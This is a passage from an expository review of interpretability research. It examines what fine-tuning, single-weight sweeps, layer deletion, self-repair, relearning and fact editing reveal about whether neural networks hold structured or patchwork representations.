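Liu and colleagues did not rerun the inductive bias probe, so we don't know whether their force-based network would pass it. Their linear readouts show that the force can be decoded from the network, but not that the network uses it. Their task was also easier. Every system had one planet, one time step and a star of the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position.

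A network can also fail the probe because fine-tuning damages what it has learned. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment with a 109-million-parameter transformer, but first fitted a linear readout for the force without changing the network. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the readout's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a readout from the raw inputs. After they fine-tuned the whole network to predict forces, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the signals for speed and distance but not for mass.

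Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the experiment on our own solar system but not the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues say they varied the star's mass tenfold in the data behind those formulas.

A correlation of 0.91 also doesn't show that the network uses Newtonian mechanics. The network may have had a rough signal for the force because force and position are closely related, without using force to predict anything. The correlation corresponds to an R² of at most 0.83, and Liu and colleagues could read out the force with an R² of about 0.9 from a network that was fitting ellipses.

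Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tried to read the internal energy of simulated supernovae from networks that predicted the explosions badly. As one would expect, the readout's correlation with the true energy was only 0.21. Full fine-tuning raised it to 0.71 because the network learned the new task from the new data.

A network can have a good map and still learn new facts without adding them to it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities. The network never received coordinates, but a world map appeared in its activations. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one kind of question about them. After training on angles, it could use the new cities in the other kinds of question too, but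 after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Training on distance questions mixed with another kind generally gave worse results than training on the more helpful kind alone, and left the new cities off the map.

A network that trained with these cities from the start placed them as well as any others, so their location in the Atlantic was not the problem. Park concludes that a network can use a well-organised map to answer questions while gradient descent stores new facts elsewhere. The carrying machine would have the same trouble if its builder could only add exceptions for particular sums. It would learn clock times one pair at a time, like the table, even though it still carried.

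How well a network generalizes after learning a new task can depend on chance differences in its earlier training. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) trained 278 networks on similar city questions, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The final training losses were all within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each network to find the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In each fine-tuning question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On new questions that mixed the two regions, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%.

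The difference came largely from the networks' internal maps. In a separate version of the experiment, supplying the true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on the mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates had no effect. Yang and Park also trained a poor network's activations to match those of a good one, which raised its accuracy to about 28%, whereas training it to match the good network's outputs left it at about 7%. How a network learns can therefore show something about its internal structure that its ordinary answers don't.

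Most of the networks did well on new questions within one region, whether or not they could handle the mixed ones. Yang and Park found that networks with poor maps did this by reshaping their maps. When they limited how fast the internal representation could change, these networks could no longer learn the task properly, and accuracy within one region then ranged from 10% to 86% across networks. Its correlation with accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.51 to 0.67.

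An inductive bias probe with such a limit might come closer to measuring what a network has already learned. The limit needs careful tuning, though, because when Yang and Park made it too strict, even the good networks stopped generalising.

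## What do small changes to the weights reveal?

Fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights at once, so it is hard to separate what the network had already learned from what the new training added. Changing a single weight by hand, with no further training, avoids that problem. One weight can affect the answers to a huge number of inputs, so the result is hard to see, but it is easy to see in networks that draw pictures.

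### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and returns that pixel's colour. Running it on all 65,536 pixels of a 256-by-256 grid gives the picture, which shows the network's output for every input. One can draw the activations of any internal unit in the same way.

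The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked one or more favourites. The site then made new pictures by randomly changing the weights of the networks that generated the favourites, and occasionally adding a unit or a connection. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue from, and nobody set the skull as a target.

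Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into a standard layered design that does exactly the same computation. They then built a second network with the same design, gave it random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

They then swept the weights one at a time, moving each through a range of values while holding the others fixed and redrawing the picture at each step. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. They report that every weight in the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way, almost always breaking its symmetry.

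Kumar and colleagues say the trained network has a fractured entangled representation, meaning that it splits one concept into disconnected copies and that unrelated concepts interfere with each other. The evolved network comes close to a unified factored representation, which holds each concept once, reuses it, and keeps independent concepts apart. Another pair of networks draws an apple. One weight in the evolved network only swings the stem, while weights in the trained network that change the apple's size also change the stem.

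### Why one weight can scramble a picture

A single row of pixels shows how this can happen. Let x run from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right, and suppose each pixel's brightness should equal its distance from the middle.

A unified network has one unit that computes the distance from the center, |x|, and multiplies it by a weight w = 1. A fractured network has a unit R that equals x on the right half and zero on the left, and a unit L that equals −x on the left half and zero on the right. Its output is aR + bL, with a = b = 1. Both networks produce the same row of pixels, but raising w to 1.2 brightens both halves equally, while raising a to 1.2 brightens only the right half.

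In an entangled network, both units also carry some unrelated pattern S, such as stripes, with opposite signs:

output = a(R + S) + b(L − S)

The stripes cancel as long as a and b are equal. When a rises to 1.2, the right half gets brighter and faint stripes appear across the whole row. Kumar and colleagues saw something similar in ReLU networks, where high-frequency patterns in the internal units cancelled out at the end.

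In a network that is fractured but not entangled, changing one weight does only local damage, as in the table of sums. When the network is also entangled, the change affects the whole row, as it does in the unified network, so the two can be distinguished by the form of the change but not by the number of affected pixels. The unified row stays symmetric, and one number describes the whole change, much as a short rule described all the errors from the disabled carry.

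### Is the comparison fair?

A meaningful change may involve several weights at once. If each unit in the trained network held a mixture of several concepts, a well-organised representation could look scrambled when weights are changed one at a time. Kumar and colleagues therefore also moved groups of weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one still broke up. This answers the objection well, because a network that was just a rotated version of the evolved one should change in about as orderly a way as the original when its weights are moved in random directions.

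A rotation doesn't change the overall size of the weights, though. If the trained network is simply more sensitive, a sweep of the same width disturbs it more. A fairer comparison would use sweeps that change the same amount of the picture.

The published examples may also be flattering. Kumar and colleagues say they chose sweeps that show both networks in their best light but are broadly representative, and they released all the sweeps for the skull, a butterfly and the apple. Earlier work also suggests that the skull is not an isolated case. Huizinga, Stanley and Clune (2017), in *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System*, swept every connection in 13 Picbreeder networks, labelled the effects by hand, and found some orderly effects in all 13. In a picture of an object under a spotlight, some connections resized only the object, others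 only its shadow, and others both.

But 12 of the 13 were the pictures that visitors had most often chosen to continue from, so they were probably better organised than most. Evolution through human choices doesn't guarantee a factored network. In the network for a picture of a dolphin, most connections affected the eye, the snout, the head and the water all at once.

A more serious problem is that Picbreeder's visitors had, in effect, selected the evolved networks for doing well on the test that Kumar and colleagues later applied. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing weights, much as a sweep does, except that a sweep changes them one at a time. If a network's pictures lost their structure under such changes, visitors had nothing worth choosing, so its line tended to die out. By contrast, gradient descent rewarded the trained network only for producing the right pixels. The evolved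 network's orderly sweeps may therefore partly reflect this selection rather than a better representation of skulls. The pictures of the internal units are less open to this objection. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, while in the trained network it appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues think the skull's evolutionary history explains this. Symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps in its ancestry, and a face-like pattern came before the skull, so later changes could build on both. They also cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, in which Woolley and Stanley gave the same evolutionary algorithm Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the open-ended search mattered more than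 the algorithm, although a larger network isn't necessarily fractured.

### Wiring and depth

Gradient descent may also have failed because of the network's architecture. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) took the converted Picbreeder network, kept the weights that were exactly 0 or 1, which encode its wiring, and retrained the rest from random values. Some of the internal units then became symmetric. They got a similar effect without evolved wiring by repeatedly removing units that closely resembled others in the same layer and retraining what was left. In one case this reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343.

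To score the results, Do and colleagues changed each non-zero weight in turn and asked an AI model that can interpret images whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. When they pruned networks to the same size with three standard methods, no weight passed. With their own method, at least 5% passed, and better training algorithms raised the score. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers.

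These results weaken the claim that only an open-ended search can produce this kind of order. But a weight passes the test whether changing it alters the picture in an orderly way or does almost nothing. The table of 10,000 sums would score nearly 100%, because it is still recognisably an addition table after one entry is changed. A network that drew a poor skull to begin with would score zero whatever its internal structure.

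### From one picture to a language model

Training covered every pixel of the skull picture, so the comparison can't show that the evolved network generalises better to unseen cases. Kumar and colleagues argue that the difference matters for learning something new, because a network that represents a face's symmetry once could draw a new face by changing a few weights. That is plausible, and the winking eye is a small example, but a sweep shows which pictures small weight changes can produce, not how quickly a network would learn them.

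Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of fracture in large models. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but got three chickens, two ducks and four geese wrong every time. An image generator from 2025 could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, and they say it may have unified its counting, or may have covered more cases while staying fractured inside. If the latter is true, correct answers don't count against fracture, even though errors count as evidence for it, so behaviour alone can't settle the question for large models.

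### Training for regularity

Sheppard and colleagues tried to produce this kind of order with gradient descent. Their unified factored organizer is a second, small network that trains alongside the main one. It is an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow bottleneck, often just two numbers in these experiments, and then tries to reconstruct it. Its input is the main network's activations. The main network has to do its task and also keep its activations easy to reconstruct:

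total loss = task loss + λ × reconstruction error

Here λ sets the strength of the pressure. Sheppard and colleagues rescale the activations first, so the main network can't reduce the error just by shrinking them. They also update the autoencoder only on the activations it already reconstructs best. Otherwise the autoencoder would learn to accommodate the irregular ones, and the pressure on the main network to make them regular would disappear.

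In networks trained to draw the Picbreeder butterfly, this produced more symmetric internal units than ordinary training did. The evidence is visual. Results varied with the random starting weights, so the published examples show successful runs. Both main examples drew the butterfly's small body slightly less well.

More regular units also don't guarantee a unified representation. In one of the two networks, many units produced nearly the same regular pattern. An autoencoder can easily compress these near-copies, but a unified representation should hold each concept only once.

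The grokking experiment gives firmer numbers. Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on half the problems in division modulo 97 and recorded how many steps they took to solve at least 99% of the other half. With weight decay alone, the median over eight runs was 98,000 steps. The table gives the median, in thousands of steps, with an organizer added. The "frozen" organizer kept its random starting weights throughout.

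| What the organizer compresses | Learns from the best-reconstructed activations | Learns from all activations | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit, across problems | 48 | 79 | 92 |
| One attention link, across problems | 8 | 38 | 1 run in 8 succeeded |
| A layer's hidden units, on one problem | 31 | 59 | 41 |
| A layer's attention, on one problem | 13 | 41 | 33 |

The best version was about 12 times faster than weight decay alone, although each step takes more computation. Without weight decay, the median fell from 1,255,000 steps to 11,000, but only six of the eight runs succeeded within four million steps.

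The experiment shows that an organizer can speed up the learning of a general rule on one task, but not that it can induce structure that ordinary training would have missed. A network that solves nearly all the unseen divisions has learned something general, and the networks without an organizer also got there, but later. Part of the benefit comes from compressing the activations at all, whatever the autoencoder has learned about them, since even a frozen random autoencoder sped up learning by two to three times when it compressed a whole layer. The division networks also started with settings that Sheppard and colleagues had tuned for this task by trial and error.

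The butterflies are better evidence that one can induce order that ordinary training misses, but the measurement is also weakest for them. Sweeping a butterfly network's weights and checking whether both wings change together would test this more directly than looking at its units.

### Flat and sharp minima

People can judge the form of a response by eye when it is a picture. For most networks, researchers measure only the size of the response, usually as the rise in the loss when the weights move away from their trained values. A trained network sits near a minimum, a point where small movements in any direction don't lower the loss. The minimum is flat if the loss rises slowly around it and sharp if the loss rises steeply. Researchers usually measure sharpness by curvature, which is 2c for a loss of cw² with a single weight w.

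A weight that can be off by 0.1 without much harm needs fewer digits than one that has to be right to 0.001, so flatness is connected to description length. This is why it appeals to people looking for simple solutions. But the raw measure of flatness can be badly misleading.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by b. It should return 1 when the input is 1, so its loss is (ab − 1)². Two solutions are a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1, and they give the same output for every input. Adding 0.1 to b in the first network changes the output to 1.1 and the loss to 0.01. In the second, it changes the output to 2 and the loss to 1. The curvature of the loss, summed over the two weights, is 4 in the first network and about 200 in the second.

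Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that rescaling a network's weights can make its minimum almost arbitrarily sharp without changing what the network computes. A difference in sharpness between two networks may therefore reflect the scale of their weights rather than the solutions they learned. The same caution applies to any sweep that moves every weight by a fixed amount.

### How fast the good region shrinks

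Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, offers a measure that rescaling doesn't affect. Instead of asking how steeply the loss rises, it asks how much of the nearby weight space keeps the loss within a tolerance ε of the minimum, and how fast that volume shrinks as ε gets smaller. For small ε,

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

(sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient and is unrelated to the λ in the organizer's loss.

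With one weight and a loss of w², the loss stays below ε when the weight is between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A loss of 100w² is 100 times as sharp as w², but λ is still 1/2 because the extra steepness changes only the constant multiplying √ε.

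Each weight that has to take an exact value adds 1/2 to λ, if the loss is quadratic in it, while a weight that makes no difference adds nothing. So 2λ is roughly the number of weights that have to take exact values. In the example with a and b, the loss depends only on the product. Every solution lies on the curve ab = 1, and λ is 1/2 at all of them, including the flat one and the sharp one.

The coefficient λ also lets us express a solution's complexity in bits. In Watanabe's theory, the complexity term is about λ log₂ n bits when the number of training examples, n, is large. For 10,000 examples, that is about 7 bits when λ = 1/2 and 66 bits when λ = 5.

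Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate them in 2023. Their method moves the weights randomly near the trained solution, with a pull back towards it, and records the average rise in loss. The result depends on settings such as the size of the random steps, so it is more useful for comparing similar networks than as an absolute figure.

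### Are simple solutions flatter or more fragile?

What small changes to the weights reveal depends on the measure, even in a simple example. Suppose a network with ten weights must return 1 in each of ten cases, and its loss is the average squared error. One solution uses a single weight for all ten cases and leaves the other nine unused. Another uses a separate weight for each case. In both, every weight in use equals 1.

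| Measure | One shared weight | Ten separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after adding 0.1 to a weight in use | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Average loss after random changes of about 0.1 to all ten weights | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Total curvature | 2 | 2 |
| Local learning coefficient | 1/2 | 5 |

The shared weight is ten times as sensitive as a separate one, which is the same fragility the carrying machine has. But a random change to all the weights does the same average damage in both networks, because nine of the ten changes are harmless in the network with the shared weight. The shared solution is much simpler as measured by the local learning coefficient. If the tolerance becomes 100 times as strict, the good region shrinks by a factor of 10 for the shared solution and by a factor of 10 billion for the separate one.

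Do and colleagues measured total curvature in small networks trained to draw combinations of three stripe patterns. Each input was three binary digits that specified which stripes to include, so there were only eight possible inputs. They counted a network as compositional if its first-layer units each responded mainly to one digit. At every network size they tested, the compositional solutions were flatter than the fractured ones.

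In the ten-case example the totals are equal, so sharing can't explain this difference, but entanglement would. In the row of pixels, the unified and the merely fractured network have the same total curvature. Adding hidden stripes raises it, because any change that stops the stripes from cancelling adds to the error. Do and colleagues similarly argue that fractured solutions spread each pattern across several units that have to work together. If that is right, low curvature is a sign that the parts don't interfere, not that the network reuses them, and a neat patchwork could be just as flat as a network that does.

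The measurement also has limits. Rescaling the weights changes total curvature, and the task is tiny. The accompanying theory is weaker than the measurement. According to the theory, nearly every good solution is compositional at the ideal width and depth, but the paper's own table of predictions gives a share of 0.26% for three stripes.

### One weight in seven billion

Some large language models depend heavily on individual weights. In 2024, Yu and colleagues found that setting one particular weight to zero in Llama-7B, which has about seven billion weights, made the model produce gibberish. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than that one, lowered its accuracy by no more than a few percentage points.

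This could happen in a patchwork as well as in a single connected model, since either can have a vital part, like the cable between the table of sums and its printer. The errors from a disabled carry point to the missing part, but gibberish doesn't show what the critical weight does. The weight may do little more than keep the model's internal signals in the range that later layers need, and a patchwork of stored answers could depend on that as much as a structured model could.

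## What do damage, recovery and edits reveal?

Removing a whole component is a cruder test than changing one weight, but the adding machines suggest clear predictions. A patchwork should lose a few isolated abilities, while a structured model should lose many related ones at once and regain them all after a single repair. Language models often fit neither prediction. Researchers can delete an entire layer, which may hold 200 million weights, without changing most of the model's outputs.

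### Deleting a layer

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn from models with 12 to 48 layers. Without retraining, the models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Swapping two neighbouring layers usually did even less harm. The first layer was the exception, because without it the models spread their predictions over so many words that the predictions were useless. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had found the same pattern.

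Transformers can keep working after losing a layer partly because of how they are wired. Each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which all later layers read. Deleting a layer removes one contribution from the total, but the others still reach the later layers. Image networks also survive the loss of a layer if they have similar bypass connections, but not otherwise. The designer chooses this wiring before training starts, so the robustness it provides is weak evidence about what the network has learned.

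The result also depends on what one measures. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) notes that a model can lose 20–30% of its layers and still score almost as well on standard measures. But in the two reasoning models it tested, removing more than a very few layers severely disrupted their ability to benefit from longer chains of reasoning. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing even one layer could sharply reduce scores in mathematics and coding while having little effect on the quality of news summaries. The layers whose removal did the most damage differed between models and tasks.

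Deleting a layer may hurt mathematics more than other tasks because the damage is general and mathematics tolerates fewer errors. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the layer contains the model's mathematics. If the deletion adds a 1% chance of a serious slip at every step, only about 37% of 100-step solutions will have no slip, while a summary with one slip may still read well. But this wouldn't explain why the layer whose deletion does the most damage differs from task to task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that early layers matter most for retrieval and later ones for reasoning, but also that the ranking depends heavily on the measure and the model.

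### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a clean, selective loss can be misleading. Jonas and Kording showed this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose design is completely known. They simulated the chip, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked after each removal whether it could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

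Some of the chip's transistors were necessary for only one game, but they were not specialized for that game. They carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use, and a game fails if it needs an operation that the missing transistor supported. The usual logic of lesion studies would wrongly conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specific to Donkey Kong.

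An isolated loss doesn't prove that a system is a patchwork, because a shared part can look like a dedicated one if only one of the tested tasks needs it. For example, if we tested the carrying machine only on 20 + 30, 41 + 52 and 27 + 35, disabling the carry would make only the last answer wrong. Testing many tasks that should share the part helps guard against this mistake, but it requires some idea of what the part does.

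### When other parts make up the loss

A part can be important even if removing it does little harm, because other components can make up for the missing one without any retraining. This is called self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how a model with seven billion weights compensates for damage. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a particular athlete played. They calculated each layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the score of the model's top answer if no other layer responds to it. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts. Without compensation, the score should have fallen by about the direct effect. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the model restored about 70% of the loss.

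McGrath and colleagues found two sources of this recovery. A later attention layer sometimes raised the answer's score more than it had before the damage, which reminded them of the mythical Hydra growing new heads. Some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads, the units in an attention layer that move information between positions in the text. They tested the models on ordinary text instead of a set of factual questions. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right word's score but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete and noisy. The amount varied widely from word to word for the same head, and removing a head sometimes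 even raised the right word's score.

One self-repair mechanism that Rushing and Nanda found is a side effect of arithmetic, though they had at first assumed that the models were repairing themselves intentionally. Before choosing a word, the model divides the numbers in its running total by their overall size. Suppose the total consists of two numbers, 3 and 4, and the 3 is the evidence for the right answer, with three heads each contributing 1. The size is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the answer scores 3/5 = 0.6. Without one head, the numbers are 2 and 4, the size drops to 4.47, and the score is 0.447. If the size had stayed at 5, the score would have been 0.4. The division has restored about a quarter of the loss, although no other part of the network has changed what it does.

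In the last attention layer of one small model, only this rescaling can respond to the loss of a head, so any self-repair there must come from it. Rushing and Nanda did see self-repair in that layer. They estimate, very roughly, that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

Cancellation can also look like repair. Suppose one head adds 1 to an answer's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by only 0.3. This looks like a 70% repair, but no other component has replaced the head. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this effect. In more than 40% of the cases they examined in one model, some single neuron made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect, but which neuron did so depended on the text.

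Cancellation seems to be a normal part of how many models work. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the running total. In five of seven model families, a layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. This tendency was absent early in training and grew as training continued. The size of the correction depended on how much the previous layer had written, so weakening a layer automatically weakens the correction. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers have studied self-repair most closely, so it can't fully explain self-repair.

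### Backups or counterweights?

The best-known case of self-repair involves sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small correctly continues with "Mary". Three attention heads do most of the copying of the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correct name normally scores 2.57 points higher than the other name, and that removing all three heads changes this lead by only 0.28. Earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. Removing these along with the main three does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

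An ordinary ablation study would therefore underrate both groups, because the backups compensate when the main heads are removed, and removing the backups has little effect while the main heads are still there. Gong and colleagues instead measure how much more damage removing each head does once the main three are gone. If one picks a known backup and some other head at random, this method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examines only the intact model. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the method no longer found the backups.

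They also removed the main heads while holding the heads their method had picked at their normal outputs. The lead then fell sharply, so the repair does depend on a change in the picked heads. This doesn't show whether those heads switch on when they are needed or were pushing against the answer all along and stop.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They asked four models with seven to nine billion weights to judge statements as true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, giving one or two neurons the values they had for the opposite statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

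Ahmad and colleagues then varied the signal by degrees. On their scale, a dose of +1 is the neuron's normal value, 0 is halfway between its values for the true and the false statement, and −1 is its value for the opposite statement. They found that the contribution of a later component to the right answer is close to a straight line:

contribution = a + γ × dose

A component with a = 0.5 and γ = −1.5 normally contributes −1, so it opposes the right answer. At a dose of 0 it contributes +0.5. The component follows the same rule throughout, but an experimenter who compared only these two points might think a backup had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight.

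Of the 81 later components examined, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between fairly well. A component that stayed inactive until the signal was gone would have produced a bend instead. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

This is good evidence against an emergency response in these cases, though it covers only one kind of question in the larger models and one circuit in GPT-2. Ahmad and colleagues also chose components whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the share of counterweights may differ elsewhere. They found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because replacing a signal with its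 opposite may not shrink the running total the way removing it does.

The dose scale also shows a problem with ablation. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 for a true statement and 2 for its false partner. Setting it to 4 for both removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0, a common way to "remove" a neuron, is a dose of −2 for the true statement. This supplies strong evidence that the statement is false, rather than removing the evidence that it is true.

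Self-repair is not a sign of structure, because none of these mechanisms requires a structured model. A patchwork with a spare copy of every entry would repair itself perfectly, and rescaling and cancellation can hide a loss in any network that has them. Self-repair mainly shows that the drop in performance after an ablation is a poor measure of what the missing part was doing.

### Relearning

Retraining a damaged system offers another way to find out what it still contains. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who tested his own memory in the 19th century, measured how much less work it took to relearn a list than to learn it the first time. For a network, one can define

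savings = 1 − (examples needed to relearn ÷ examples needed at first)

If a skill took 1,000 examples to learn and 50 to relearn after the damage, the savings are 95%. But high savings may only mean that the damage left most of the weights nearly right, which could also happen in a network that had memorised a list.

A sharper test is to retrain the system on a few cases of the damaged skill and check whether the other cases recover too. They should recover in the carrying machine but not in the table of sums.

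Plaut (1992), in *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, ran this test on a small network that had learned the meanings of 40 written words. Plaut cut enough connections to leave only about 20% of the words correct, then retrained the network on half of the words. Accuracy on the other half rose from 20% to 68% when the cuts were among the connections that refine a rough meaning into an exact one, but didn't improve when the cuts were near the input.

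Plaut attributes this to the different jobs the two sets of connections do. One set refines meaning, and words with similar meanings need similar refinement, so relearning one word helps with others. The connections near the input map spelling to meaning, which has little regularity to exploit because words like "cat" and "cot" look alike but mean different things. The same network can therefore pass or fail the test depending on where it is damaged, so the result applies to the damaged part rather than the whole system.

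People show a similar range of results. Plaut describes a man who lost much of his ability to read after a fall. He practised 12 of 24 words with the irregular spelling "-ough", and afterwards he could also read seven of the 12 he had not practised, up from one. Other patients relearned the words they practised but made no progress on the rest.

### Recovery without a rule

Untrained cases can return even when they share no rule with the retrained ones, so their return doesn't by itself show structure. Hinton and Plaut (1987) had already demonstrated this in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*. They taught a network 100 random pairs of ten-digit binary strings, then disrupted this knowledge by teaching it five new pairs. When they retrained it on just ten of the old pairs, the other 90 at first improved almost as much as those ten.

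A network with two weights shows why. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both inputs are on in case A, and only the first is on in case B. The right answers can be any two numbers. If damage adds random errors e₁ and e₂ to the weights, the network's answer to B is off by e₁. Retraining on A alone subtracts (e₁ + e₂)/2 from each weight, which corrects A and leaves B off by (e₁ − e₂)/2. If the two errors are independent and equally large on average, this halves B's mean squared error. B improves because it shares a weight with A, even though no rule connects their answers.

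An experimenter could also get opposite results from the same network by damaging it in two different ways. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that in simple linear networks the effect reverses if the weights have decayed towards zero instead of drifting at random. Relearning some associations then makes the others worse. In the two-weight example, if the right answers are independent random numbers, centred on zero and equally large on average, retraining on A after decay increases B's mean squared error by a quarter.

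Something similar happens in language models. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested methods meant to make a model forget chosen facts, such as the years of 20th-century events. They retrained the treated models on some of these facts and tested them on others that can't be inferred from the first group. The models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them.

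The years of unrelated events follow no common rule, so this recovery isn't evidence of a structured model of history. It is more like reconnecting the cable between the table of sums and its printer. The result may also depend on how the model learned the facts. Deeb and Roger warn that forgetting can look more thorough when a model learned the facts in a late round of fine-tuning than when it learned them in its original training.

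A retraining test therefore needs a baseline. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes recovery, which depends on what the network learned before the damage, from generalisation, which doesn't. Training a fresh network on the same few cases shows how well it can handle the rest by generalisation alone. Another baseline is to teach the original network a list of random pairs as well, then damage the skill and the pairs in the same way. If the skill returns no more readily than the pairs, its recovery is no evidence of a shared rule.

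### Changing one fact

Editing is more delicate than damage because it replaces one piece of knowledge and leaves the system running. Changing one entry in the table of 10,000 sums affects one answer, while changing one in the table of digit sums affects 199. One might therefore expect an edit to a structured model to also change the other answers that depend on the edited knowledge.

Several methods edit a language model by finding layers that seem to store a fact and adjusting their weights. If an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits that tests for such consequences, and found that the leading methods failed to change the models' knowledge consistently. MQuAKE, a benchmark from 2023, uses questions that require an edited fact as one step in a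 chain of reasoning. The edited models could usually repeat the new fact but did very badly on these questions.

Much of this failure probably comes from how the edit puts the fact into the weights, although it looks like the result of a patchwork in which each fact has its own entry. Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, and this beat the weight-editing methods they tested. A model that can draw the consequences of a fact in its prompt must have some of the necessary connections.

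Ordinary training can have the same problem. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as the name of a composer followed by the title of a work. The models then couldn't name the composer when given the title, although models can generally do this when the fact is in the prompt. Park's network had a good map of the world, but failed to put new cities on it after some kinds of fine-tuning. A new fact that stays isolated is therefore weak evidence about how a model organises the facts it already had.

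As *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al., 2024) points out, it is also unclear what should follow from a false fact. If the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it is presumably in Italy, but the edit doesn't settle whether Rome hosted the 1889 World's Fair or someone moved the tower afterwards. A benchmark can therefore score only the consequences that its makers consider obvious.

Editing one fact in a model can also change its output for logically unrelated facts. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, tried to predict which facts would change. For pairs of facts, they compared the activations each fact produces in one middle layer before any edit. They then edited one fact and measured how much the model's output for the other changed. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation between activation similarity and output change was 0.70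 to 0.92. Comparing the facts' gradients, the measure used earlier as a sign of memorisation, gave weaker correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

Baser and colleagues chose 1,000 pairs for each model to cover a wide range of effects, which probably makes the correlations higher than they would be for random pairs. The results still suggest that facts with similar activations tend to change together. But this doesn't show that the facts are connected in a useful way, because the measures record only the size of a change, and a sensible update and an unwanted error can get the same score. If an edit to a political fact disturbs an unrelated fact about music, that is a sign of entanglement, which a patchwork can also have.

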